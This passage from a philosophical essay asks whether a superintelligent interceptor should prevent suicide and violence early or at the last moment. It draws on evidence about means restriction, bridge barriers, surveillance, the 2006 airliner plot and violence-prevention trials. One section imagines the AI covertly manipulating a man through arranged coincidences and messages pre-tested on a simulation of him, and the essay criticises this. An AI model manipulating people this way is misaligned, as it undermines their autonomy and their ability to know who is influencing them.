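In 1963, more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales involved domestic gas. Over the next decade or so, the gas industry switched to a much less toxic supply, mainly because it was cheaper. Clarke and another criminologist, Pat Mayhew, reported in 1988 that total annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most of Europe. Suicides involving gas almost disappeared. The total fell by about 2,000, almost as many as the gas suicides in 1963, so relatively few people seem to have switched to another method.

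Like a gun that won't fire at a person, the new gas supply restricted nobody and protected even people who had never heard about the change. Other things that affect suicide also changed between 1963 and 1975, so the gas supply may not explain the whole fall in suicides.

Sri Lanka's suicide rate was among the highest in the world in 1995, at about 47 per 100,000 people. The government banned the most toxic pesticides that year and another pesticide in 1998, and by 2005 the rate had halved. David Gunnell and colleagues calculated in 2007 that there were 19,769 fewer suicides between 1996 and 2005 than in the previous ten years. They found no matching trend in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war. Much of the fall seems to have come from more people surviving attempts rather than fewer people attempting suicide.

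Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 reviews and also concluded that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduce suicide rates. The results for poisons in general are less clear. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, describe a review of 62 evaluations from 26 countries. In the median case, suicides involving the restricted poison fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people, but the overall suicide rate fell by only 0.09. Purtle and colleagues see little evidence that people switched methods. The small fall in the overall rate is weak support for that view, but it is also weak evidence of switching, because national suicide rates change for many reasons.

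### Barriers at known sites

In 2013, Jane Pirkis and colleagues combined nine studies of barriers at known suicide sites. As Purtle and colleagues report, such deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites, rose by 44% at nearby sites, and fell by 28% across the cities studied.

These percentages apply to different starting numbers. Suppose a city has 100 such deaths a year, 55 at the site and 45 elsewhere. An 86% fall at the site prevents about 47 deaths, and a 44% rise elsewhere adds about 20, so the total falls by about 27. Displacement would offset roughly two in five of the deaths prevented at the site, which is a lot, but the barrier would still save many lives.

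The 44% rise now looks doubtful. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* notes that it depends largely on small numbers, so deaths at nearby sites were almost as likely to have fallen as risen. One of the larger studies, from Toronto, found that deaths at nearby bridges rose by 63% in the first years after a barrier went up. The same researchers later found a 20% fall over the longer term, and thought that news reports about bridge suicides had probably caused the early rise.

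Pirkis and others from her group have since updated the analysis. In *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, Shin and colleagues (2025) found 17 studies, including some of railways and cliffs. The table gives their results for physical measures used alone.

| Where they counted deaths | Change in the 2013 analysis | Change in the 2025 analysis | 95% confidence interval in 2025 |
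|---|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 86% fewer | 91% fewer | 79% to 96% fewer |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 44% more | 1% fewer | 28% fewer to 38% more |
| All deaths by the same method | 28% fewer | 23% fewer | 8% to 35% fewer |

People might still have switched to a different method. Too and colleagues estimated that suicides by other methods rose by 4% and that all suicides fell by 3%, but neither change was statistically significant. The true change in all suicides could plausibly be anywhere from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. The estimates are this uncertain partly because known sites account for so few suicides, about 1% of the total in Australia. Preventing nine in ten of those deaths would lower the national total by less than 1%, which is too small a change for Too and colleagues to have detected.

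A bridge fence in Washington, DC, is a simpler test because a neighbouring bridge was an obvious alternative. According to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, deaths at the fenced bridge fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2 after 1986, while deaths at the neighbouring bridge rose only from 1.7 to 2.0. Even if the fence caused that whole increase, the increase offset less than a tenth of the fall in deaths at the fenced bridge.

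*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports that suicides by jumping across the Australian state of Victoria were 65% lower than expected after a barrier went up on one bridge. But their share of all suicides fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%, so most of the 65% seems to depend on the statistical model's estimate of what would have happened without the barrier.

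The number of reviews also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Steeg and colleagues found that reviews of barriers kept including the same few sites, all in high-income countries. Authorities tend to build barriers where deaths have recently been high, and deaths at some of those sites would have fallen anyway, though that could hardly explain a 91% fall. *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, a national survey in Switzerland, found a fall of about 72% across 15 protected sites. This lower figure may be more realistic, because a national survey is less likely to leave out sites where the measures failed.

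### Two Californian bridges

San Francisco finished installing a net along the full length of the Golden Gate Bridge in early 2024. The bridge had averaged about 30 suicides a year for decades. There were eight in 2024 and four in 2025, with none from June to December, and then one early in 2026 (Branch, *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*). Suicides were 73% below the earlier average in 2024 and 87% below it in 2025, according to the Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *89 Years of Innovation at the Golden Gate Bridge* (2026). In September 2026, two US senators introduced a bill to pay for barriers elsewhere (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*).

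San Diego's Coronado bridge got a much cheaper deterrent in 2019. The resident who suggested it intended it as a "visual, psychological deterrent" and not to work like a fence, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Officials hoped it would slow people down long enough for them to reconsider or for emergency crews to arrive.

The change at the bridge had no measurable effect on suicide attempts. In *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention*, Austin, Song and colleagues (2026) counted 227 attempts there in the 22 years before the change and 71 in roughly six years after it. The rate was about 10 a year before and 12 a year after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, but the numbers are large enough to rule out a benefit close to that of the Golden Gate net.

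The net makes the act fail even if the person is determined, whereas the Coronado deterrent worked only if it changed the person's mind. Incomplete physical barriers have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* compared four bridges and found that deaths fell by 63% at one and 74% at another, but did not change significantly at the other two.

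This evidence mostly supports last-moment interception. Jamming Daniel's gun is more like the net, since it doesn't depend on persuading him. A recorded voice asking him to think again would be more like the Coronado deterrent. It might be worth trying, but it shouldn't be his brother's only protection.

The Golden Gate net also deters people, as visible barriers deter crime, because anyone who looks down from the rail can see it. Branch reports that bridge staff stopped 94 people in 2025, about half the earlier yearly average, which suggests that fewer people came but many still did. The district won't say how many people the net has caught.

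### What happened to people stopped at the bridge

Long before the Golden Gate Bridge had a net, Richard Seiden of the University of California, Berkeley, investigated the common belief that people stopped from jumping there would just kill themselves somewhere else. His 1978 study traced 515 people who were stopped at the bridge between 1937 and 1971, and found that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. If most of them had been determined to die, many more would be expected to have died by suicide, since some had had four decades to try again.

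The remaining 6% is about 31 people. Even if only half of them died by suicide, that would be 3% of the group. At a typical American rate of 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 0.3% of the general population would die by suicide in 25 years. The people Seiden followed were therefore probably still at much higher risk than most people, even though the great majority survived.

That risk can last for decades. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed people for 37 years after an attempt and found that suicides were still occurring near the end of that period. It also cites a common estimate that 10–15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it, although the risk is highest in the first months and years.

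Seiden's results may be better than this estimate because the 515 people in his study were probably less determined, on average, than the people who died. A person who hesitates at the rail is easier to notice and stop, and some of the 515 might have turned back without help. A superintelligence that stopped everyone would also stop the most determined people, and more of them might try again. Hospital studies have a similar problem, because they usually leave out anyone whose first attempt was fatal.

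Seiden's study also can't show what happens to people who are stopped and then go free without help. Police often take people they stop to hospital, as officers did after an incident on the Coronado bridge in June 2026. Some of the 515 may have survived because of later care, or because their families learned how serious things were. The study is therefore stronger evidence for stopping someone late and then helping them than for only stopping them.

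### From decision to action

If suicidal intentions often pass quickly, even a brief obstacle could save a life. For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Thomas Simon and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter said they had acted within five minutes of deciding, and about 70% within an hour. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues, looked at the time between the first thought of suicide in an episode and the attempt. Of 82 patients who had recently attempted suicide, nearly half said it was ten minutes or less.

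These answers depend on people's memories of minutes of extreme distress, and some may have preferred to describe the attempt as a sudden impulse. The studies also included only survivors. If people who plan for longer are more likely to die, the interviews would underestimate how long intentions usually last. A quick decision can also follow years of suicidal thoughts, and someone who acts within five minutes of deciding might be in the same state again a month later.

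Travel distance is a rough check that doesn't rely on memory. Austin and colleagues found that the median road distance from home was 18.3 kilometres for people who went to the Coronado bridge and 10.7 kilometres for people who made similar attempts elsewhere in the county. Most of those who went to the bridge had time to turn back on the way. But the researchers could not tell who had decided before setting out, so a long journey doesn't prove a long-standing plan.

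Laws that make people wait before buying a gun provide evidence about a longer delay. According to Purtle and colleagues, a review by the research organisation RAND found moderate evidence that these laws reduce gun suicides but only limited evidence that they affect suicides overall. A waiting period can't delay anyone who already owns a gun, so these laws might not reduce the total number of suicides much, even if most crises are short.

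If a person decides to attempt suicide and acts within five minutes, an interceptor may be able to predict nothing days earlier except that the person is unhappy. Accurately predicting suicide weeks ahead is already very hard, and fast decisions may be one reason. Fast decisions also leave little time for early help aimed at that particular attempt, but a barrier could still work, as could stopping the person at the last moment if the response is fast enough.

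### Detecting a person and intervening late

Cameras and sensors at public sites are probably the closest people have come to last-moment interception. Everyone can move freely until something suggests that a person is in danger, and then somebody tries to reach that person. In *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces*, Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence that this works and found only 15 studies, several of them about the same sites.

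The most useful study followed a South Korean bridge through two changes. First, the operators added a system that automatically alerted staff to possible danger. Almost three years later, they added a physical barrier and kept the alerts.

| Change at the bridge | Times staff intervened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts added | 140% more than before | No significant change (between 41% fewer and 156% more) |
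| Physical barrier added as well | 63% fewer than with alerts alone | 77% fewer than with alerts alone (between 29% and 93% fewer) |

Staff stopped many more people without any clear fall in deaths, for several possible reasons. Many of the extra interventions may have been false positives, involving people who would have turned back anyway. Staff may have been too slow to reach those in the greatest danger. Or the alerts may have saved lives while the number of attempts was rising, as the Korean researchers suggested. There were also too few deaths to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

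Other sites had similar results. On another Korean bridge, recorded rescues rose from 15 to 93 in the year after sensors were installed, while deaths stayed at five or six a year. However, a well-publicised prevention project there may have attracted more people. Cameras made no significant difference at underground stations in Vienna or Stockholm. In Victoria, neighbourhoods with more cameras at their stations had slightly fewer railway suicides, but other differences between the neighbourhoods could explain that.

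Only one of the 15 studies found a clear fall in deaths after a system with automatic detection was introduced, and that system's sensors were also part of a physical barrier. The evidence for barriers is therefore much stronger. Joyner and colleagues emphasize that detecting someone helps only if a rescuer can arrive in time. They also mention earlier research suggesting that some people may act sooner if they think someone is about to intervene. An interceptor that revealed itself before it could block the act could therefore make things worse.

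The Golden Gate Bridge gives a rough idea of how often late human intervention fails. Before the net was installed, staff stopped about 190 people a year and about 30 died. If everyone they stopped would otherwise have died, the staff missed 30 out of 220, or about one in seven. If some would have turned back on their own, the failure rate among real attempts was higher. The worked example in an earlier section assumed a late block that fails one time in a hundred, far less often than these trained staff did at a site they watched constantly.

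A superintelligence could react much faster than the staff, but with only better cameras it would be in the same position as the operators of the Korean bridge before they built the barrier. Voice of San Diego reported in July 2026 that the state transport agency planned both a full barrier on the Coronado bridge and 20 cameras that use AI to detect unusual activity. The agency said the details were still undecided and would not say that the cameras were for preventing suicides.

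Joyner and colleagues found no studies testing whether systems that forecast a suicide attempt, or try to recognise someone's emotional state, reduce suicides. The surveillance evidence therefore concerns noticing people who are already at a dangerous place, and doesn't show whether someone could safely make the kind of prediction an interceptor makes about Daniel on Monday.

### From suicide to killing someone else

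Daniel has been thinking about his brother all week, so the evidence about five-minute decisions may not apply to him. It is more relevant to a man who grabs a gun during an argument and is horrified an hour later. Stopping that man once may be enough. If Daniel still hates his brother on Saturday, the interceptor may have to stop him again, and Seiden's results don't show how likely that is. Even for suicide, Seiden counted deaths, not further attempts.

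People stopped from killing themselves may also react differently from people stopped from killing someone else. Many suicidal people are unsure whether they want to die, and those who survive often get sympathy and treatment. Paul Nestadt, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins who treats people after suicide attempts, told Voice of San Diego that everyone then in his care was grateful to be alive. His patients are not a random sample of survivors, but a similar report about people who had attempted murder seems unlikely. Daniel is more likely to face arrest, and he might blame his brother for that too.

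In other ways, a second murder attempt may be harder than a second suicide attempt. Daniel would have to get near his brother, who can move away once he knows about the first attempt, and Daniel may be in prison by then. The suicide evidence gives some reason to hope that Daniel would give up, but it would be reckless to assume that 94% of would-be killers would.

Autonomy also raises a different question when the person being stopped is the one in danger. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he made an exception that allows a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that this doesn't really infringe the person's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

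Some suicidal people are in a similar position, because they may be acting in a crisis on a wish they would reject the next day. Stopping them briefly lets them decide later, and the evidence that many never try again suggests that the wish often doesn't last. But the man in Mill's example had not noticed the danger. Mill's argument is harder to apply to someone who has thought carefully for years, perhaps because of a terminal illness, and still wants to die. Several countries let some people in this position get medical help to die. A superintelligence that blocked every suicide forever would be making that decision for them.

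Nobody has a comparable claim to decide whether Daniel's brother dies. An interceptor can therefore block Daniel every time he tries, without first working out whether his wish to kill is settled or temporary. In this respect, blocking a murder is easier to justify than blocking a suicide.

Waiting is harder to justify in Daniel's case, however, because his brother bears the risk that the block will fail. If an interceptor leaves a suicidal person free until the last moment, the person who gets the freedom also bears that risk. Some people might accept it to avoid several days in a locked ward.

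## The case for acting earlier

Even if the interceptor's block never failed, Daniel's brother might spend several minutes looking at a loaded gun before it came. The block would also come too late to stop Daniel from becoming someone who tried to kill his brother.

### Harm before the final act

The kidnapped boy in Sterba's example survives because the police stop the car, but by then strangers have seized and terrified him. According to *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*, Sterba's 2019 book did not count the trauma of being grabbed as a significant evil.

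In *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil*, Hasker (2020) found that hard to accept. Sterba's principle requires God to prevent significant harm, so beyond some threshold of harm, leaving a victim to suffer must violate the victim's rights. Hasker thought a forcible abduction would surely exceed that threshold, so God would fail in an obligation by leaving the boy with that trauma. If God prevented all serious harm, bystanders would have little reason to step in, and the world would be "a sort of moral kindergarten".

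Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, replied that the boy's remaining suffering is significant but not horrendous. He suggested that God might allow it so that bystanders have something serious to prevent, though he himself thinks God should prevent the significant harm too. That concession considerably weakens the case for using his policy as a model. It also seems unfair to make a child suffer for a bystander's moral education, and a superintelligence would have even less excuse than God for doing so.

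One solution is to treat the abduction as a harm in itself and apply last-moment interception to it too. The interceptor could stop the kidnappers as they reach for the boy, without waiting for an attempt on his life. Hasker points out that a bystander could not easily prevent a well-planned abduction, because it may take only seconds and the kidnappers may be armed, but a fast interceptor could still stop it.

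The same solution works less well for Daniel, because pointing a gun at someone is itself a crime, and jamming the gun doesn't prevent it. To spare his brother the sight of the gun, the interceptor would have to keep the front door locked or stop Daniel's car. To also spare his brother the fear of seeing Daniel parked outside, it would have to act even sooner, when Daniel had done nothing more than park.

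The rule for comparing early detention with a late block can include this kind of harm. Keep the earlier symbols (p for the share of correct flags, s₁ and s₂ for the success rates of detention and the late block, H for the killing, C for one detention), and let h be the harm the victim suffers before the final act. Early detention prevents h whenever it works, and the late block never does, so early detention is better when

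p[(s₁ − s₂)H + s₁h] > C

Even if both methods were perfect, early detention would be better whenever ph > C. In the earlier example, 8% of the flags raised an hour ahead were correct, so acting on them would be worthwhile if the victim's ordeal were worse than about 12 people each losing an hour. That is plausible, since a few minutes at gunpoint could give someone nightmares for years. Only 0.09% of the month-ahead flags were correct, so the ordeal would have to be worse than about 1,100 people each losing a month, which is much harder to believe. Harm before the final act is therefore a good reason to stop Daniel on the drive over, but a poor reason to lock him up weeks earlier on weak evidence.

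### What waiting does to Daniel

If a mediator settles the quarrel on Monday, that prevents the attempted killing as well as the death, and Daniel will only have fallen out with his brother. If nothing stops him until the gun jams on Friday, he could spend years in prison for trying to kill his brother, who may never speak to him again.

Whether the jammed gun makes Daniel less blameworthy depends on a puzzle philosophers call moral luck. Most people think nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, but they also tend to blame people more when things turn out badly, even if the outcome was due to chance. Thomas Nagel, who helped make the puzzle famous in the 1970s, gave the example of a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. He made the same choice as a successful murderer, but the law usually punishes him less.

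An interceptor that jams guns does what the bird did, but deliberately and every time. If results affect how much blame people deserve, jamming the gun benefits Daniel morally, because it keeps him from becoming a murderer. If only his choice matters, he is as guilty as if he had killed his brother, and the interceptor could have helped him morally only by acting before he chose.

Nagel also discussed luck in the situations people face. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if he had emigrated before the Nazis came to power. Early prevention gives Daniel this kind of luck by keeping him from standing in front of his brother with a gun. If he spends Friday in a cell still wanting to shoot, one could fairly object that he is no better a person, only an untested one. The objection is weaker if he has made peace with his brother, because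 he no longer wants to shoot him. Many people have probably avoided doing something terrible partly because nothing ever tempted them to, and few of them would want to be tested.

Daniel might even prefer early detention for selfish reasons. Suppose he would get ten years in prison for attempted murder, while early detention would last five days, until the danger passed. If there is a 10% chance that he will pull the trigger, he would lose an average of one year of liberty if no one stepped in early. Whenever the chance is above about one in 730, he would lose less time on average by being detained early.

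However, that treats his choice as a matter of chance. Whether he fires is up to him, and if he decides on Tuesday never to do it, the detention gains him nothing. He might also reasonably think he knows himself better than the interceptor does. If he doesn't trust himself, he can ask a friend to keep the gun, much as some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry. An interceptor could make that easy to arrange without forcing it on him.

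### The 2006 aircraft plot

Daniel's attempt ruins his life, but it also proves to everyone else that he was dangerous. There is no such proof if he is detained early, so deciding when to act also means deciding how much proof to go without.

British and American officials disagreed about how early to act in 2006, when British police were watching a group of men suspected of planning to blow up transatlantic airliners. *Why I suspect jittery Americans nearly ruined efforts to foil plot* (Hayman, 2009) gives the view of a senior London police officer who helped lead the operation. In June 2006, officers secretly searched the luggage of one suspect, Abdulla Ahmed Ali, and found a powdered soft drink and a large number of batteries. They later bugged a flat he had bought, watched the men experiment with turning drinks containers into bombs, and listened to them record martyrdom videos.

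The police were convinced that the men were planning an attack, but let them continue in order to gather enough evidence for a conviction. Hayman and his senior colleagues felt so sure of their control that they took turns going on holiday. He was in Spain on 9 August when he learned that Pakistan had arrested Rashid Rauf, a suspected link between the group and al-Qaeda. If the men heard about it, they might attack sooner, so the police rushed to arrest them that night and the next morning. Hayman strongly suspects that American officials had lost their nerve and were involved in Rauf's arrest.

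CBS News' *U.K.: U.S. Undercut Terror Arrests* reports that the arrests came two days before a planned dry run, in which one man would try to take an explosive drink bottle through airport security. At the first trial, the prosecutor admitted the group had not made a viable bomb or chosen a date. In September 2008 the jury convicted three of the eight defendants of conspiracy to murder, but not specifically of a plot against aircraft. It acquitted one man and could not agree on the other four. British officials thought up to five other would-be bombers might have escaped because the arrests came early.

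Michael Chertoff, the US homeland security secretary, denied that the two countries had disagreed about the timing. He also defended acting early, because he had seen plots succeed when people waited too long. He said that after the danger had passed, it was easy to claim that "we could have cut it a little bit closer".

The arrests made it impossible to find out how close the attack was. Police insisted that the men had planned to strike within days. But according to a report quoted by the blogger Shakes, a British official told an American broadcaster that the suspects had not bought airline tickets and that some did not have passports. EBSCO's *London Trans-Atlantic Bomb Plot* reports that juries eventually convicted seven of the eight defendants, so the early arrests made the case harder to prove but did not prevent convictions.

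British police wanted to wait for better evidence but still act well before the bombers were on the planes. Part of their difficulty came from the rules of evidence rather than from timing. As a former American intelligence officer told CBS News, British courts do not hear evidence from intercepted communications, so the police may have needed to wait longer than if a jury could have heard everything they knew. An interceptor whose records a court could use might be able to stop a plot like this earlier and still prove its case.

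The plot also shows that the last safe moment to act can change suddenly. The police had bugs, cameras and constant surveillance, but an arrest in another country still ruined their plan in one evening. A superintelligence would have to leave some margin for what other people might do, especially when a mistake could destroy several aircraft.

### A racing experiment with earlier and gentler corrections

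Acting earlier can also allow a smaller intervention. Oh and colleagues tested something like this in a racing simulator, where people drove with one of two safety filters or with none. Their study is one of the few experiments on how a last-moment block feels to the person it overrides.

The 83 participants drove a powerful BMW around a simulation of the Silverstone circuit in England, with a slower car to overtake. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar average experience, one of which got no assistance. Each participant drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with any assistance their group received, then alone for five more. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups that they might get help from an AI.

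The last-resort filter took over only at the edge of the safe set. The smoother filter limited how quickly the car could approach that edge. Thirty times a second, it looked for the smallest change to the driver's steering, accelerator and brake that would satisfy

V(next state) ≥ 0.7 × V(current state)

where V is the safety value described earlier. If V is 10, the next step may not take it below 7, and the step after that may not take it below 4.9. The permitted drop shrinks as the car gets closer to danger, so the filter starts with small corrections before the last safe moment. With both filters, arrows on the screen showed the driver the direction and size of every correction.

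| | Last-resort filter | Smoother filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% | None |
| Average change to the driver's inputs | 0.305 | 0.184 | None |
| How far drivers felt in control | Less than in their first session | Significantly more than with the last-resort filter | Highest on average, but not significantly above the smoother filter |

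The inputs ran from −1 to 1 on each control, so 0.305 is a substantial change. The smoother filter intervened more often, but drivers using it felt more in control than those using the last-resort filter. They also found the ride smoother and were more satisfied than either of the other groups.

The smoother filter made driving safer too. Its drivers left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, though the difference in collisions was not significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. In the final session, drivers from both filter groups got slower while the unassisted drivers kept improving. The filter groups may have come to rely on the help, but the difference could also be due to chance.

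The two filters differed in more than timing, so the result doesn't show that people prefer earlier intervention. The last-resort filter ignored the driver's inputs once it took over, whereas the smoother one stayed as close to them as possible. In a separate test with a computer driving, Oh and colleagues replaced the 0.7 with values from 0 to 0.9. Higher values, which make the filter act earlier, gave a smoother ride but changed the computer's inputs more. The human drivers may therefore have felt more in control because the corrections were gentler, not because they came earlier. No human driver in the study tried a filter set to 0, which would act as late as possible but still make the smallest correction that worked.

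The drivers who missed a braking point still wanted to stay on the track, so the filter helped them do what they were already trying to do. But Daniel wants to kill his brother, and small corrections that steered his car away from his brother's street would frustrate him just as much as a jammed gun, perhaps for longer. The experiment suggests that an interceptor should correct people's mistakes early and gently, for instance if Daniel were about to run over his brother by accident, but it can't show how people feel when something stops them from doing what they fully intend to do.

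People can also feel in control without being in control. The smoother filter altered the drivers' inputs for almost a third of the session, yet they felt about as free as people driving alone. This was harmless in a simulator where arrows showed every correction, but it would be a little alarming without the arrows.

### Trials of early help

Researchers have also tested early programmes that try to reduce violence by changing how people act in a conflict, without forbidding anything. One of the best studied is Becoming a Man, which offers boys in Chicago schools an hour-long group session each week. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man*, most American homicides begin as arguments, and many people react to a provocation almost automatically. The counsellors try to slow that reaction. If a boy thinks a stranger is scowling at him, they suggest he ask what a camera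 would see. The stranger might be scowling about a parking ticket. The boys then work out for themselves how to respond.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combined four randomised trials with 9,804 young people. In the first, taking part reduced violent-crime arrests by 45%. The second also had promising results, which the Crime Lab later summarised as a reduction of about half. But a third trial had mixed results, mostly not statistically significant, and in the other, the boys in the programme did no better than the control group and possibly worse. Across all four, the estimated reduction in violent-crime arrests ranged from 19% to 37%, depending on when researchers measured it, and only the high end was statistically significant.

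The Crime Lab could not explain why the results varied so much. The programme costs no more than about $1,850 per participant a year, and its estimated benefits were two to ten times its costs. Even so, an interceptor could not assume that a version of it would work on any particular person, especially within a few days.

READI Chicago offered much more help to men in much greater danger. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 2,456 men, whom the programme found through an algorithm, outreach workers and referrals from prisons and jails. READI offered the treatment group an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change habits of thought. Before the trial, 35% of the men had been victims of a shooting. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per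 100 men.

The programme did not significantly change the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance, an index of three kinds of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment for testing three measures (p = 0.13). In an earlier version of the paper, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) also reported that arrests for other serious violence were 13% higher among participants, though that estimate was very uncertain.

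The men referred by outreach workers did far better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, and both results remained significant after adjustment. The gains were concentrated among men the algorithm also rated as high-risk. Outreach workers knew things not in police records and often passed over men who did not seem ready to change. This suggests that an interceptor offering help should predict who would benefit from it as well as who is dangerous.

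READI also shows that weak predictions work much better for offering help than for deciding whom to detain. The figures in the earlier version imply about 3.3 shooting and homicide arrests for every 100 comparable men without the programme. Police don't solve every shooting, so the true number of shooters was probably higher. Still, an authority that detained these men would have locked up dozens for each such arrest it prevented. Offering dozens of men a job they don't strictly need is expensive, but it doesn't wrong them.

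Some other programmes have stayed more effective as they grew. Heller's *When Scale and Replication Work* reports two randomised trials of summer jobs for young people in Chicago and Philadelphia. Taking part consistently reduced their involvement with the criminal justice system, even when the programmes expanded or changed.

None of these trials tested an offer of help to one man four days before a predicted killing. But even a modest effect could be useful alongside a late block. Suppose mediation lowers the chance that Daniel will try to shoot his brother from 10% to 8%, about the smallest proportional effect in the Becoming a Man estimates. If the block fails one time in a hundred, his brother's risk of death falls only from 0.1% to 0.08%. Daniel's chance of attempting murder falls by two percentage points, a hundred times as much. When a reliable block already protects the brother's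 life, the main benefits of early help are that it can spare him the fear of an attack and keep Daniel from committing the crime.

### When help becomes manipulation

A superintelligence might be far better at changing people's minds than any counsellor. Suppose it arranges Daniel's week so that he hears a song from his childhood in a café, a colleague mentions losing a brother, and his phone shows him an old photograph. On Thursday he calls his brother and apologises. Nobody has forbidden him anything, and he thinks the idea was his own.

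Many people would find the week of coincidences more disturbing than a jammed gun. The jammed gun stops Daniel from getting what he wants, but it doesn't change what he wants. He also knows that something stopped him, so he can be angry or complain. After the week of coincidences he can't do either, because he doesn't know that anything happened. If autonomy means running one's life by one's own judgement, the early, invisible influence seems to violate it more deeply than the late, open block.

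On the other hand, manipulating Daniel lets him keep his liberty and his brother, and he may lose both if his gun is jammed instead. If he said years later that he was glad to have been manipulated, as he well might, that would be weak evidence, since an interceptor that could change his feelings about his brother could presumably also change his feelings about the manipulation.

A superintelligence that can foresee the effects of both speaking and staying silent will shape what Daniel does either way, but some kinds of influence are still worse than others. A defender of hidden influence could add that everything influences people, including friends who choose when to raise a subject and advertisers who choose music. This is a serious point, but a doctor who can't avoid affecting a patient's decision about surgery can still avoid lying about the risks.

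Disclosure is probably the most useful test. Daniel should know who is trying to influence him, what they predict and what they want, and the influence should still be able to work once he knows. An offer of mediation passes, because it can still help him when he knows the reason for it. The coincidences would probably stop working once he learned who had arranged them.

He must also be able to refuse without a penalty, and the interceptor has to respect his refusal. If it comes back every hour with a new argument, he isn't free of it, even if he can refuse each time. In the READI trial, 45% of the men offered a place never started, which is disappointing for the programme but good evidence that they could say no. If everyone accepted a superintelligence's offers, that might suggest the offers were too well designed to refuse.

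| What the interceptor does | Does Daniel know who is acting and why? | Can he refuse? | Could it work if he knew everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him the prediction and offers a mediator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets an old friend to call, without telling him who asked | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Arranges a week of coincidences | No | No | Probably not |
| Openly jams the gun | Yes | No | Yes |

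Jamming the gun fails the test of refusal because it is a restriction, so it needs a different justification, which is that Daniel is firing at someone. The friend's call is borderline, and it would become help if the friend admitted that the interceptor had suggested it.

Disclosure and the freedom to refuse are not quite enough when the persuader is very capable. Suppose each honest message has only a 5% chance of persuading Daniel, and the interceptor can accurately simulate his reaction to 100 different messages. If the chances are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one message would work, because the chance that all 100 would fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The interceptor could then send only a message that works. The message would be true and Daniel would be free to refuse, but the interceptor would have chosen it because the simulation showed that he wouldn't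 refuse.

To rule this out, an interceptor could send the message it would send to anyone in a similar quarrel, without first testing it on a simulation of him. It could also leave the conversation to a human mediator, who will sometimes choose the wrong words. It should give him reasons that bear on the decision, such as what prison would be like or what the quarrel was really about, rather than try to catch him when he is tired. The camera question in Becoming a Man meets this standard because a boy can also use it to question what his counsellor says.

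These limits make help less effective, and they might be too strict if nothing else could save the brother. Most people would lie to a man with a knife who asked where his victim was hiding. But an interceptor with a reliable late block can make Daniel an honest offer on Monday and accept a refusal, because it can still stop the bullet later.

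## Constant watching and power held in reserve

If Daniel turns down the mediator and the interceptor respects his refusal, the interceptor must still watch him so that it can jam the gun on Friday. It must also watch everybody else, since its predictions miss some attackers, and be able to overrule any of them instantly. The lock on the brother's front door requires neither constant watching nor the power to overrule people. It keeps Daniel out without identifying him, and nobody could use it to control the rest of his life.

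### How much the interceptor has to see

Some of the watching could be very narrow. A gun with a small camera and a chip might lock when aimed at a person, without keeping recordings or sending data to anyone. It would intrude on Daniel's privacy about as little as the sensor that sets off his car's airbag. But it would stop only shootings, and he could use a kitchen knife or a pillow instead. Stopping those attacks too would require a system that watches the room and interprets what the people in it are doing.

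Early prevention based on predictions doesn't avoid this problem. To predict on Monday what Daniel will do on Friday, the interceptor has to know about the quarrel and has probably read his messages, which is more intimate than seeing him raise a gun. An interceptor that made no predictions and reacted only to final acts could know much less about people's lives.

A check may need a justification even if it keeps no record. In December 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police cameras that compare passing number plates with a list of wanted vehicles. It held that the cameras interfere with the rights of every driver they scan, even if there is no match and the computer deletes the number immediately. The court reasoned that people in a free society should be able to travel without constantly having to account for their honesty. It still allowed such checks for sufficiently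 important reasons, and preventing murder would presumably be one.

### A power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, which he calls freedom as non-domination. His best-known example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. Pettit thinks this slave is still unfree, because he lives by his master's permission and has to keep his master happy. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted.

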